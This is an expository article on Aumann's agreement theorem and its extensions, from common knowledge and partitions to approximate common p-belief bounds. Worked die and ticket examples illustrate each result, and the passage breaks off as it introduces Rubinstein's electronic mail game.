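# Agreement and No-Trade Theorems: How Far Apart the Beliefs of People with a Common Prior Can Be

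## The setting: a shared prior, private information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and game theory that limit how far two people's probabilities can differ if they started from the same probabilities and then received different information. The mathematician Robert Aumann began the subject with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proved that two such people must hold the same probability for an event once their probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied the idea to markets and proved that, under similar conditions, people will not trade merely because they expect different things. Later researchers have worked out how large a gap can remain, and how often, when the conditions hold only in part.

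If two people start with the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and now disagree, they must have learned different things. Little else follows until we know what each of them knows about the other's opinion. Two doctors who have each seen a different test result may disagree widely without either having made a mistake. If they have told each other their opinions, and each knows that the other has taken them in, a remaining disagreement is much harder to explain. Making this contrast exact requires a model of who knows what.

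### A fair die and two observers

Someone rolls a fair die where neither Ann nor Ben can see it. They are interested in the event A that the die shows four or less. A truthful helper tells Ann only whether the die shows 6, and tells Ben only whether it shows 5. Ann and Ben both know that the helper works this way.

A *state* is a complete description of how things are, including what each agent has learned. Here the number on the die is description enough, because the number settles what the helper tells each of them, so there are six states. An *event* is a set of states, and it happens when the true state is one of its members. A is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. The *common prior* is the one probability distribution over all the states that both agents held before receiving private information. For a fair die it gives each state 1/6, so the prior probability P(A) is 4/6, or 2/3. (Whether real people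 can be supposed to share a prior is a dispute of its own; with a die nobody minds.)

Ann's information sorts the states into two groups. If the helper says "not 6", Ann cannot tell 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 apart; if the helper says "6", she knows the state is 6. Such a division is called a *partition*, and its groups are called *cells*. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {5}. An agent learns only which cell contains the true state.

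*Conditioning* is what a Bayesian does with that news. Wei Dai's blog post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* has a handy description of it: set the probability of every excluded state to zero, then scale up the remaining ones, keeping their ratios, until they sum to 1. When Ann hears "not 6", she strikes out the 6, and each of the other five states goes from 1/6 to 1/5. Four of them belong to A, so her probability for A is now 4/5. As a formula, with C for the cell she is in:

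P(A given C) = P(A and C) / P(C) = (4/6) / (5/6) = 4/5.

If she hears "6", A is impossible and her probability is 0. By the same arithmetic, Ben's probability is 4/5 unless the die shows 5, in which case it is 0. A probability that results from conditioning is called a *posterior*. X denotes Ann's posterior for A, and Y denotes Ben's.

| Die shows | Prior probability | Ann's posterior X | Ben's posterior Y | Gap between X and Y |
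|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

With probability 2/3 the two agree exactly. With probability 1/3 their probabilities for A differ by 4/5, because one thinks A very likely and the other knows it is false. So people with a common prior can disagree widely even when neither has reasoned badly.

### Why posteriors average out to the prior

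A person's average posterior, weighted by probability, must equal the prior. Ann's posterior is 4/5 with probability 5/6 and 0 with probability 1/6, so her average is (5/6)(4/5) + (1/6)(0) = 2/3, which is the prior P(A). Ben's average is also 2/3. This requirement is called the *martingale condition*, after the term in probability theory for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

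It holds for any partition whatever. To average Ann's posterior, multiply her posterior in each cell C by the chance of landing in that cell, and add up:

sum over cells of P(C) × P(A and C) / P(C) = sum over cells of P(A and C) = P(A).

P(C) cancels, leaving the probabilities of the separate parts of A, which add up to P(A). Ann therefore cannot expect the helper's news to raise her probability on average. If she did, she should already have raised it. News that might raise it from 2/3 to 4/5 must also carry some risk of lowering it. Since her probability after the news averages 2/3, the chance that it is 4/5 or more is at most (2/3)/(4/5) = 5/6. In the die example, the chance is exactly 5/6.

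Because both averages equal the same number, X − Y averages zero, so Ann cannot be systematically more confident. If one person's probabilities are reliably higher than another's over a long run of comparable questions, differing information does not explain it, and the cause is probably the prior or the updating.

The average has to be over the prior, before anyone has learned anything. Once Ann has heard "not 6", she does not expect Ben's posterior to equal hers. For her, Ben's posterior is 4/5 with probability 4/5 and 0 with probability 1/5, an average of 0.64, which is below her own 0.8. She expects Ben to be less sure than she is because she knows something relevant that he doesn't, and this is not a sign of irrationality.

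### Knowledge, mutual knowledge and the endless list

An agent *knows* an event in a given state when the agent's whole cell lies inside the event. If the die shows 2, Ann knows that it does not show 6. She does not know A, because her cell contains 5, which would make A false. Neither Ann nor Ben ever knows that A is true, though each sometimes knows that it is false.

Modelling knowledge with a partition idealises it. This approach requires that whatever an agent knows is true, that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it, and that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not. The last assumption is the least realistic, because it fails for real people whenever a possibility has never occurred to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), without this assumption an agent's information need no longer divide the states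 into separate cells, and a 1998 result by Dekel and colleagues showed that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness.

An event is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, which is a weak condition. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, each knows that the others know that, and so on.

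An event is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, described it as the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning about knowledge. This endless list of conditions is usually attributed to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) used it to explain how people coordinate. Lewis's own account differed slightly. He worried that no finite mind could hold infinitely many thoughts, so he wrote of *reasons to believe* and looked for a finite basis for them. This basis is a state of affairs, such as a public announcement, that gives everyone reason to believe three things: that it holds, that everyone else has reason to believe it holds, and that the thing in question is true. The endless list then follows, provided that people can count on one another to draw the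 same conclusions. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that the beliefs are true.

An old puzzle suggests that the higher levels of the list matter. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten barbecued ribs, and all three have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. Everyone therefore knows that at least one face is messy. Everyone also knows that everyone knows it; for example, Cathy can see that Jennifer can see Mark's messy face. The third level fails because Cathy cannot rule out that her own face is clean. If it were, Jennifer would see only Mark's messy face and could not rule out that hers was clean too. If both their faces were clean, Mark would see no messy face and could not rule out that nobody was messy. So Cathy cannot rule out that Jennifer cannot rule out that Mark cannot rule out three clean faces.

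Now the cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped. Nobody moves at the first two rings, and at the third all three reach for a napkin. Each of them already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement still changed what they did.

### Self-evident events

In 1976 Aumann made common knowledge usable in mathematics by replacing its endless list of conditions, which nobody can check one by one, with a finite test (the sociologist Morris Friedell had published an earlier analysis). The test uses *self-evident* events. An event is self-evident if every agent knows it has happened whenever it happens. In terms of partitions, this means that each cell of every agent's partition lies either wholly inside the event or wholly outside it. An event E is common knowledge in a given state if some self-evident event contains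 that state and lies inside E.

This matches the list. If the true state is in a self-evident event B that lies inside E, then everyone knows B, and so everyone knows E. This holds at every state in B, so anyone who knows B also knows that everyone knows E, and the same step can be repeated without end. For the converse, we start with E and remove every state in which someone does not know E. We then remove every state in which someone does not know what is left, and continue in the same way. With finitely many states the process must stop, and whatever remains is self-evident.

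The event "Ann's posterior is 4/5" is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and Ann knows it in all five states. When Ben hears "not 5", he thinks 6 is possible, so in states 1 to 4 he does not know that Ann's posterior is 4/5. Both of them know it only in state 5. But Ann cannot tell 5 from 1, so even in state 5 she does not know that Ben knows it. Her posterior is therefore never common knowledge, although it is mutual knowledge in state 5.

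Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that the match holds in spaces with infinitely many states. They also cover the more limited list of conditions that Aumann used, in which Ann knows the event, Ben knows that Ann knows it, Ann knows that Ben knows that she knows it, and so on. Some philosophers still see a real difference behind the formal match. Cubitt and Sugden argued in 2003 that Lewis's account, which is based on reasons to believe, cannot be reconciled with Aumann's, which the agreement theorems use.

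### Joining cells

Striking out states tests one event at a time. To find everything that is common knowledge in a given state, it is quicker to build outwards:

1. Take Ann's cell that contains the true state.
2. Add every cell of Ben's that overlaps what you have so far.
3. Add every cell of Ann's that overlaps the result.
4. Keep alternating until nothing new comes in.

The set at the end is the smallest self-evident event containing the true state. An event is common knowledge at the true state exactly when it contains that set. Game theorists call the partition made of all such sets the *meet* of the agents' partitions.

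In the die example, suppose the die shows 2. Ann's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Ben's cell {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} overlaps it, and together they contain all six states. The same result follows from any other number. The whole state space is therefore the only event that is common knowledge, so Ann and Ben have common knowledge of nothing except the set-up itself. When both assign probability 4/5, neither knows that they agree.

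Now the helper also announces, in front of both, whether the number is odd or even. Ann's cells become {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4} and {6}, and Ben's become {1, 3}, {5} and {2, 4, 6}. If the die shows 3, Ann's cell is {1, 3, 5}. Ben's overlapping cells, {1, 3} and {5}, add no new states, so the joining stops. It is therefore common knowledge that the number is odd and that Ann's posterior is 2/3. Ben's posterior is not common knowledge, because it is 1 if the die shows 1 or 3 and 0 if it shows 5, and Ann does not know which. If the number is even, Ben's posterior is common knowledge and Ann's is not. The two posteriors differ in every state, so it is common knowledge that Ann and Ben disagree. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which applies only when the values of both posteriors are common knowledge.

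The same procedure explains the effect of the cook's announcement. The three diners have eight states, one for each pattern of clean and messy faces. Before the announcement, joining the cells connects all eight. Afterwards everyone can tell the state with no messy face from the rest, so it becomes a cell of its own and joining the cells connects only the other seven. Somebody is messy in each of those seven, so that fact is now common knowledge.

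Two mistakes are common in applying the procedure. One is to leave out states that everybody knows to be false. If the die shows 5, Ann and Ben both know that it does not show 6, but 6 still belongs in the calculation, because Ann thinks the number may be 1, in which case Ben would think it might be 6. The other mistake is to intersect the cells instead of joining them. Intersecting gives {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}, which is what the two would know if they pooled everything they had heard. When both give A probability 4/5, pooling would make them certain of A, so two people can agree on a probability without having used all the evidence available to them.

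### Common knowledge of the partitions

This setting assumes that Ann knows Ben's partition, that Ben knows she knows it, and so on. She must know which states he can tell apart, but not which cell he is in. The assumption looks strong, and Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology I*, examined whether, in what sense and why one may make it.

The definition of a state partly answers this. A state describes everything relevant, including what each agent has learned, so if Ann is unsure how Ben gets his information, the list of states is incomplete. Suppose she thinks the helper is equally likely to answer Ben's question about the 5 or to tell him nothing. Then there are twelve states, one for each number with each kind of helper. Ben's partition has three cells: "not 5", "5", and silence, in which he holds the prior 2/3. Ann's doubt about Ben is now ordinary uncertainty about the state,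 and everyone can know the new partitions. In a 1999 paper, Aumann formalized the idea by building states and partitions from sentences about the world and about what each agent knows.

Repairing the model this way requires a stronger assumption about the common prior. Before the helper spoke, Ann and Ben must have agreed that each face of the die had probability 1/6 and that there was an even chance the helper would leave Ben uninformed. The symmetry of the die gives them a reason to agree on the first probability, but they have no such reason to agree on the second.

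## Deciding whether two openly known opinions can differ: Aumann's agreement theorem

Suppose Ann and Ben share one prior, there are finitely many states, and every cell of each partition has positive probability. By Aumann's theorem, if at some state it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is x and Ben's is y, then x = y.

### The proof

Let C be the smallest self-evident event containing the true state, found by joining cells. Ann's posterior is commonly known to be x, so it equals x at every state in C.

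1. C is a union of Ann's cells, which do not overlap. Call them C1, C2 and so on.
2. Her posterior in each cell is x, so P(A and C1) = x × P(C1), and likewise for the others.
3. Adding these equations gives P(A and C) = x × P(C).
4. Ben's cells also fill C exactly, and his posterior is y in each, so P(A and C) = y × P(C).
5. P(C) is positive, so we can divide by it: x = P(A given C) = y.

The agreed number is therefore the probability an outsider would give to A after learning only what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben.

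Steps 1 to 3 do not use Ben's opinion, so if only Ann's posterior is common knowledge, it must still equal P(A given C). Ben's posterior may vary within C, but its average over C must equal Ann's posterior. For example, when the helper announced an odd number, Ann's posterior of 2/3 was common knowledge, and Ben's possible posteriors of 1, 1 and 0 average 2/3.

Two people can agree without having used all their evidence between them, as when both held 4/5, and this can happen even when their opinions are common knowledge. Suppose the helper tells Ann whether the number is in {1, 2, 5} or {3, 4, 6}, and tells Ben whether it is in {1, 2, 6} or {3, 4, 5}. Two of the three numbers in each set are four or less, so both give A a probability of 2/3 whatever the die shows, and this is common knowledge. Yet if they pooled what they had heard, they would always know whether A was true. For example,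 Ann's {1, 2, 5} and Ben's {1, 2, 6} leave only 1 and 2, so A would be true.

### How to apply it

With a table of states, the procedure is short:

1. Check that both people's probabilities come from one prior.
2. Find C by joining cells from the true state.
3. Look up Ann's posterior at every state in C. If it takes more than one value, her opinion is not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply. Do the same for Ben.
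4. If each posterior is constant on C, the two constants must be equal. If they are not, there is a mistake in the table, such as a miscalculated posterior or a second prior.

In the original die example, both posteriors vary over C, so the argument fails at step 3. The theorem therefore allows the gap between 4/5 and 0 when the die shows 5, a case in which Ann does not know Ben's opinion.

People usually misuse the theorem by skipping steps 1 and 3 and treating any difference of opinion between sensible people as an error. *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?* (White and Haghani, 2025) introduces an interview with Aumann by crediting him with proving that rational, truth-seeking people cannot "agree to disagree". The introduction doesn't mention the common prior, and a newcomer would be unlikely to guess that "agree" refers to common knowledge.

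Real disputes come without a table, so step 3 needs a substitute. Bonanno and Nehring (1997) point out in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* that once opinions are common knowledge, announcing them again is uninformative. So we can ask whether either person could still learn anything from hearing the other's current probability. If Ben states his probability and Ann changes hers, or Ben cannot tell whether she will, the theorem does not yet apply to them.

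### Knowing each other's opinion is not enough

As before, the helper tells Ann whether the number is in {1, 2, 5} or {3, 4, 6}. This time Ben hears whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 5} or {4, 6}. The die shows 1.

Ann's posterior is 2/3. Ben's is 3/4, since three of his four remaining numbers are four or less. Ann knows Ben's posterior, because it would be 3/4 at 1, 2 or 5, the only numbers she thinks possible. Ben knows Ann's, because it is 2/3 whatever the number is. So each knows the other's posterior, and the two posteriors still differ.

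The opinions are not common knowledge, because Ben does not know that Ann knows his. He thinks the number may be 3, in which case Ann would be in her other cell, {3, 4, 6}, and could not tell whether he held 3/4 or 1/2. If she told him that she knew his opinion, he could rule out 3, and his probability would fall to 2/3. This case is a variant of a four-state example in Aumann's paper. Adding levels of "each knows that the other knows" does not guarantee agreement unless we add all of them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that for any finite number of levels, there are examples in which the opinions still differ.

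### Which opinions can be openly shared?

Two people with a common prior cannot always have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event E coincide. *Agreeing to Agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2003) shows that they can exactly when there is a finite, non-empty event F with two properties. At F, it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether E has happened, and this remains true once F itself becomes common knowledge.

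Suppose Ann and Ben each roll a die and see only their own number. They cannot openly agree on a probability, other than 0 or 1, that Ann's number is higher. Let C be the set of states that remain once their opinions are common knowledge, and let m be the highest number either of them holds in any state in C. If only Ann ever holds m, then when she does she is certain that her number is higher. If Ben ever holds m, he is then certain that hers is not higher. Each person's posterior is constant on C, so one of them has a posterior of 0 or 1 throughout C, and they cannot agree on anything in between. The argument does not require fair dice. Lehrer and Samet's example is the probability that one firm is more profitable than another.

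### Expectations, averages and ranges

The same proof works for a quantity instead of an event if P(A and C1) is replaced with the sum, over the states in C1, of the quantity times the state's prior probability. If two people with a common prior have common knowledge of their expected values for next year's rainfall, those values must be equal. Nielsen extended the theorem in 1984 to quantities in infinite state spaces, where the information need not be a list of cells. His version also contains the one-sided result above. As Pawlowitsch and colleagues restate it, wherever one person's expectation is common knowledge, it equals the expectation given the information the two have in common.

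McKelvey and Page proved in 1986 that, for a class of summaries that includes the simple average, all the individual probabilities are equal if their summary is common knowledge. The proof for two people and a simple average is short. Write m for P(A given C). X and Y each average m over C, so if X + Y is constant there, it is 2m. Within any of Ann's cells, a share X of the probability lies in A, so the average of X² over C equals the average of a quantity that is X on A and 0 elsewhere. The same holds for Y. The averages of X² and Y² therefore sum to the average of a quantity that is 2m on A and 0 elsewhere, which is 2m × m = 2m². But the average square of a quantity that averages m is at least m², and it equals m² only if the quantity is constant. So X and Y are both constant and equal to m.

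In the original die example, the average of the two opinions is 4/5 when the number is 4 or less and 2/5 otherwise. If the helper announces an average of 2/5, both people learn that the number is 5 or 6. Each could already rule out one of those, so each now knows the number, and both probabilities fall to 0.

The theorem also has a version for opinions given as ranges. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies between a1 and b1 and that Ben's lies between a2 and b2. Pawlowitsch and colleagues proved in 2026 that the two ranges must overlap. In the finite case the proof takes one more line. P(A given C) is a weighted average of Ann's posteriors in the cells that make up C, so it lies in her range, and it lies in Ben's for the same reason. Their posteriors therefore differ by at most the sum of the widths, (b1 − a1) + (b2 − a2). For example, it cannot be common knowledge that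 Ann is at 60 to 70 per cent and Ben at 80 to 90, but it can be common knowledge that she is at 60 to 75 and he is at 70 to 90, in which case they may be as much as 30 points apart.

This version also fixes a technical weakness. If opinions can take a continuum of values, any exact value usually has probability zero, so a theorem about exact values has little to apply to.

The ranges have to be intervals. Bonanno and Nehring give an example that can be adapted to the die. Ann hears nothing, so her probability that the number is four or less is 2/3. Ben hears whether the number is four or less, so his probability is 1 or 0. It is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 2/3 and that Ben's is something else. This is consistent with the theorem because the smallest interval containing 0 and 1 also contains 2/3.

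### Decisions in place of probabilities

The proof relies on the fact that if A has the same probability given each of several non-overlapping cells, it has that probability given their union. Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently observed that a rule for choosing actions can have the same property. The statistician Leonard Savage had named it the *sure-thing principle* and illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying real estate before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys without waiting for the result.

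Cave and Bacharach proved that if two people follow the same decision rule, the rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, and what each intends to do is common knowledge, then they intend to do the same thing. The proof is Aumann's, with "takes action a" in place of "gives A probability x".

Aumann credited Bacharach with a story about two detectives, Alice and Bob, who trained at the same police school and are working separately on a murder. The night before they must report, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest but share no clues. Once both plans are common knowledge, the theorem implies that they will arrest the same person.

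Moses and Nachum found a flaw in 1990. Their counterexample has three suspects, Adams, Brown and Clark, and a police rule. A detective who knows the culprit indicts them, one who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has cleared nobody arrests nobody. Everyone knows that Detective Columbo has cleared either Brown or Clark, and that Detective Maigret has no clues. Columbo will arrest Adams in either case and Maigret will arrest nobody, so they disagree even though all of this is common knowledge.

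The rule seems to satisfy the sure-thing principle if we consider only sets of suspects, but it fails once the states also record what Columbo has found. He then has two cells, "cleared Brown" and "cleared Clark", which do not overlap and which both lead to the arrest of Adams. Their union contains every state. Maigret knows only that the true state is somewhere in that union, and under the rule he arrests nobody. Moses and Nachum objected that the principle should not apply to this union, because we would have to ask what Columbo would do if he knew only that he had cleared one of the two men and did not know which, and nobody can be in that position about his own findings. Probabilities avoid this problem because P(A given C) can be calculated whether or not anyone could know exactly C.

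Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, repaired the theorem by replacing the older principle, which compared one person's decisions in two states, with one that compares two people in the same state. If Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, and also knows her decision, he should make the same decision. Maigret violates this principle, since he knows that Columbo is at least as well informed and will arrest Adams, yet arrests nobody. Samet also required that the principle still hold when a third detective is added who knows only what is common knowledge. That detective knows that Alice and Bob are both better informed, and knows both their decisions. He must make the same decision as each of them, so Alice and Bob must have made the same decision. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, proved that the impossibility of agreeing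 to disagree is equivalent to an extended form of the sure-thing principle. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, offer another formulation that avoids the flaw.

Two doctors who follow the same protocol may therefore both apply it correctly and still openly plan different treatments. The protocol may leave out what one doctor knows about what the other knows.

### Taking away one premise at a time

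Aumann's theorem does not hold without a common prior. If Ann thinks the die is fair, Ben thinks it is loaded, and neither learns anything more, they can openly hold different probabilities for A indefinitely. The other premises fail in less obvious ways.

Aumann's theorem can fail when a person's information does not form a partition. Suppose the helper tells Ann "not 6" if the number is 1 to 5 and "not 5" if it is 6. If she knew this rule, she would infer from "not 5" that the number was 6. Suppose instead that she only strikes out the number he mentions. Her probability that the number is at most 4 is then 4/5 in every state, while Ben, who hears nothing, has 2/3. These opinions can be common knowledge, although Ann and Ben started from the same prior and nobody has told her anything false. Step 3 of the proof fails because her information sets, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, overlap,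 so adding them up counts the first four numbers twice. Her average posterior is also 4/5 instead of the prior, 2/3.

Not every such lapse does this damage. Suppose the helper speaks only when the number is 6, and Ann draws no conclusion from silence. Her information is {6} if he speaks and all six numbers if he does not. These sets overlap, but the overlap is itself one of her information sets, so the double counting can be corrected. Samet proved in 1990 that the theorem still holds if whatever people know is true and they know that they know it, even if they fail to notice what they do not know. Geanakoplos had found weaker sufficient conditions in 1989. Ann violates Samet's conditions in the case with two kinds of message. When the number is 6, she has ruled out 5, but she thinks the number may be 1, in which case she would not have ruled out 5. So she does not know that she knows the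 number is not 5. Both results still assume that people never know anything false.

**Events of probability zero.** Conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, so a prior doesn't determine what to believe after learning an event to which it gave probability zero. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives an example with four states, a, b, c and d, and a common prior that puts all its weight on d. Alice learns whether the state is in {a, d} or {b, c}, and Bob learns whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. Suppose the state is b. The prior allows Alice to become certain of b and Bob to become certain of c, so that she gives b probability 1 and he gives it probability 0. Each is then certain of the other's opinion, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

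"Certain" here means giving probability 1, which is weaker than knowing. Bob has not ruled out state a, where Alice would think differently; he only gives it probability zero. Yang and Brandenburger restore agreement with three conditions. People must be certain of their own probabilities. Anything they are certain of must count as part of their information. Where both could condition on the same event, they must assign the same probabilities given that event at the true state. Under these conditions, agreement requires neither partitions nor a common prior over the whole state space.

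**Sets of priors.** Some people who know very little use a set of priors rather than commit to one number. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the die is fair, and that a coin, tossed independently, has a chance t of heads that could be anything from 0 to 1. The helper tells Ann whether the answers to "is the number four or less?" (event A) and "did the coin land heads?" match. If they match, her probability for A is 2t/(1 + t), and if they do not, it is 2(1 − t)/(2 − t). As t runs from 0 to 1, either expression covers everything between 0 and 1. So whatever she hears, her opinion about A spreads from exactly 2/3 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which statisticians call *dilation*. Ben, who hears nothing, still holds exactly 2/3. All of this can be common knowledge, so they can share a set of priors and still openly hold different opinions. Their ranges must overlap, however, because the interval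 argument applies to each prior in the set separately.

In *The Quantum Agreement Theorem*, García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026) proved that observers who learn by measuring a quantum system must still agree if the order of their measurements makes no difference. When the order matters, they constructed cases in which the observers are openly certain that they disagree, though never with one assigning probability 1 and the other 0. In *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026) attribute those cases to a non-standard updating rule, and prove that the theorem holds whenever all the measurement outcomes have a joint probability distribution.

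### Is it trivial, and does it ever apply?

Aumann wrote that he was publishing the note with "some diffidence", since with the framework in place the result is "mathematically trivial". The proof is indeed just a sum over cells. Most of the work went into defining common knowledge, and without that definition it is easy to get the conclusion wrong, as the example with opinions of 2/3 and 3/4 shows.

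The objection that the theorem never applies has more force. Real people seldom have common knowledge of each other's exact probabilities, and those who come close need approximate versions of the theorem. But the theorem also implies that when two people's opinions are openly known and different, at least one of its premises is false. Aumann observed that people who respect one another do disagree heartily, and that one might take this as evidence against equal priors. He did not think it conclusive, because they may suspect one another of systematic bias in handling the evidence. For example, Ann may stay at 2/3 after hearing Ben's 3/4 if she thinks he tends to overlook unwelcome news. In that case his number is no longer a posterior in Aumann's sense, and their disagreement is no evidence about their priors.

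## Bounding the gap when opinions are only nearly common knowledge

When Ann and Ben tell each other their probabilities over the phone, they usually fall slightly short of common knowledge. Ann may have misheard, and Ben may suspect that she did. Aumann's theorem then does not apply, however small the doubt. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with high-probability belief and showed that a small doubt allows only a small gap between the two people's probabilities.

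### Common p-belief

An agent *p-believes* an event if her posterior for it is at least p. An event E is *evident p-belief* if every agent p-believes E whenever it happens, a weaker condition than being self-evident. An event F is *common p-belief* in a given state if some evident p-belief event E contains that state and everyone p-believes F throughout E. If p is 1 and every state has positive probability, common p-belief is the same as common knowledge.

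This definition is equivalent to an endless list: both agents p-believe the event, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, found that the alternating list, in which Ann p-believes that Ben p-believes that Ann p-believes the event, can be much weaker. One of his examples can be restated with a fair die. The helper tells Ann which of {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the number, and tells Ben which of {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} does. The die shows 3, and the event is "three or less". With p = 0.6, every line of the alternating list holds, yet the event is not common 0.6-belief. Ben gives 2/3 to the event (the number is 1 or 3) and 2/3 to Ann's 0.6-believing that he 0.6-believes it (the number is 3 or 4), but only 1/3 to both at once (the number is 3). This cannot happen with knowledge, because someone who knows two things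 also knows their conjunction.

To find out how close two opinions are to common knowledge:

1. List the states in which both posteriors have their actual values.
2. Choose p, and strike out every state in which someone gives the states still listed a total probability below p.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out. If the true state is still listed, the opinions are common p-belief there.
4. Look for the largest p that passes.

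In the original die example, if the die shows 5, Ann's posterior for "four or less" is 4/5 and Ben's is 0. This pair of opinions occurs in no other state. Ben is certain that the die shows 5, but Ann gives it only probability 1/5, so the opinions are common 1/5-belief and not common p-belief for any higher p. If the die shows 2, the same pair of opinions occurs in the states {1, 2, 3, 4}. Ann and Ben each give this set probability 4/5, so the opinions are common 4/5-belief.

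### The bound and its proof

Monderer and Samet proved that if it is common p-belief that Ann's posterior is x and Ben's is y, then x and y differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − p. At p = 0.95, the permitted gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5. The improvement matters most when p is 1/2 or less, because the older bound is then at least 1 and rules out nothing.

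In Neeman's proof, let p be above 0 and let E be the evident p-belief event. Let F be the set of states in which Ann p-believes E, and G the set in which Ben does.

1. E lies inside both F and G, because E is evident p-belief.
2. F is a union of Ann's cells, and E has probability at least p in each of them, so P(E given F) is at least p. Since E lies inside G, P(G given F) is at least p too. In the same way, P(F given G) is at least p.
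3. Each of Ann's cells in F contains a state of E, where she p-believes that her posterior is x. She cannot be wrong about her own posterior, so it is x throughout F. Adding up the cells, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem, gives P(A given F) = x. Likewise P(A given G) = y.
4. Let m be the probability of A given both F and G. At least a share p of F lies in G, so x is at least pm. Even if A fills all the rest of F, x is at most pm + (1 − p).
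5. The same limits apply to y. Both opinions lie in one interval of width 1 − p.

Either opinion might be almost 1 − p away from m, but they cannot both be that far away in opposite directions, because an opinion cannot be far above m when m is near 1 or far below it when m is near 0. Adding the two maximum distances therefore gives a looser bound than necessary, 2(1 − p).

When the die shows 5, F is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, G is {5}, and m is 0. With p = 1/5, the interval runs from 0 to 4/5. Ben's probability is 0 and Ann's is 4/5, so the gap equals the bound. When the die shows 2, the bound is 1/5 and the gap is 0.

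The bound is also exact for high values of p. Neeman showed this with a three-state example, restated here with tickets numbered 1 to 11. Someone draws a ticket at random, and the event is "ten or less". The helper tells Ann whether it is ticket 11 and tells Ben whether it is ticket 1. If the ticket is anything from 2 to 10, Ann is certain of the event and Ben gives it probability 9/10. Each of them also gives probability 9/10 to the ticket being from 2 to 10, so their opinions are common 0.9-belief. These opinions differ by 1/10, which equals the bound for p = 0.9.

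p is easy to overestimate if you ask only how sure each person is of the other's opinion. In the earlier case where Ann held 2/3 and Ben 3/4, each knew the other's posterior for certain. But Ben gave probability 1/4 to the 3, where Ann would not have known his. The opinions were therefore common 3/4-belief, and the gap of 1/12 was well within the bound of 1/4.

If Ann has no idea what Ben thinks, p is close to 0 and the bound rules out almost nothing, though other theorems still limit how often a large gap can arise. The bound also requires Ann and Ben to have exactly the same prior. If their priors differ slightly, the gap can be somewhat larger.

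### Long chains of "I know that you know"

A long finite chain of knowledge does not guarantee a small gap. Suppose a ticket is drawn at random from a box of tickets in five groups, numbered 0 to 4, each with nine times as many tickets as the one before. A helper tells Ann whether the ticket's group is in {0, 1}, {2, 3} or {4}, and tells Ben whether it is in {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ann and Ben each judge the probability that the group's number is odd.

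| Group | Tickets | Ann's posterior | Ben's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose the ticket comes from group 2. Ann considers groups 2 and 3 possible, and Ben's posterior is 0.1 in both. Ben considers groups 1 and 2 possible, and Ann's posterior is 0.9 in both. Each therefore knows the other's posterior, yet the two are 80 percentage points apart. If we add more groups at the same rate and draw the ticket from the middle one, Ann and Ben can have any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge of their posteriors, and the gap stays at 80 points.

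The opinions are only common 0.1-belief, so the bound on the gap is 0.9, and the example doesn't violate it. For any higher p, group 3 drops off the list because Ben, on hearing "3 or 4", gives it a probability of only 0.1. Group 2 then drops off because Ann, on hearing "2 or 3", gives it the same probability, and group 1 follows. Group 4, the exceptional case, is several steps from group 1 but contains most of the tickets.

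### The electronic mail game

Economists know the weakness of finite chains of knowledge best from the coordination problem in Rubinstein's (1989) *The Electronic Mail Game*. The two players, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls Lizzi and Joanna, must each choose whether to stay or go. A bad day has probability 0.51 and a good day 0.49. Each player gains 2 if both stay on a bad day or both go on a good day. Anyone who goes alone loses 4, and every other outcome is worth 0.

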